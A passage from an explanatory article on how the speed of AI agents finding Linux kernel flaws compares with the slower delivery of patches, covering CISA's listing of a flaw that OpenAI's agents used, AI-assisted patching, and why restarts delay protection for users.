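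Waiting for an official warning leaves users exposed for even longer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the kernel flaw from OpenAI's July incident to its list of exploited flaws in late August and recommended patching it by August 30, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*. By then, more than five weeks had passed since OpenAI's agents used it.

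### Whether AI-assisted patching will close the gap

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they have the advantage of knowing which kernel they run and how they configured it. LinuxSecurity describes research in which automated tools analysed thousands of patches to determine the conditions under which each flaw matters. An administrator with such a tool could skip an emergency restart when the flaw is in a driver that the company's kernel doesn't include. Agents can also adapt a fix to an older kernel and run the tests that a distribution needs before it releases an update. Canonical's move to a two-week update cycle suggests that distributions can release updates faster when they have to.

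If OpenAI and others keep finding flaws before attackers do, kernel developers may eventually run short of serious flaws to fix. That would help even people who update slowly. There was little sign of it in October, though, when each flaw cost OpenAI less to find than in July.

Protection may not reach users as fast as agents do, mainly because AI speeds up reading and writing code, while much of the delay comes from other steps. A hospital may postpone the restart an update needs because a machine is in use, and a developer may postpone it because a build is running or many windows are open. Defenders have to test whether an update breaks other software, such as an accounting program, and attackers don't. More fixes also give attackers more clues about vulnerabilities and administrators more updates to approve.

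AI-assisted patching will probably narrow the gap most where one company controls both the update and the restart. A cloud provider can move customers' work to an updated machine and restart the old one. Chrome can install an update in the background and needs only a browser restart, which takes seconds. Linux machines that people manage themselves will improve more slowly, because their owners would have to accept frequent restarts or pay for live patching. A developer who restarts a laptop once a month could stay exposed for weeks even if an agent wrote, tested and shipped every fix on the day somebody found the flaw.
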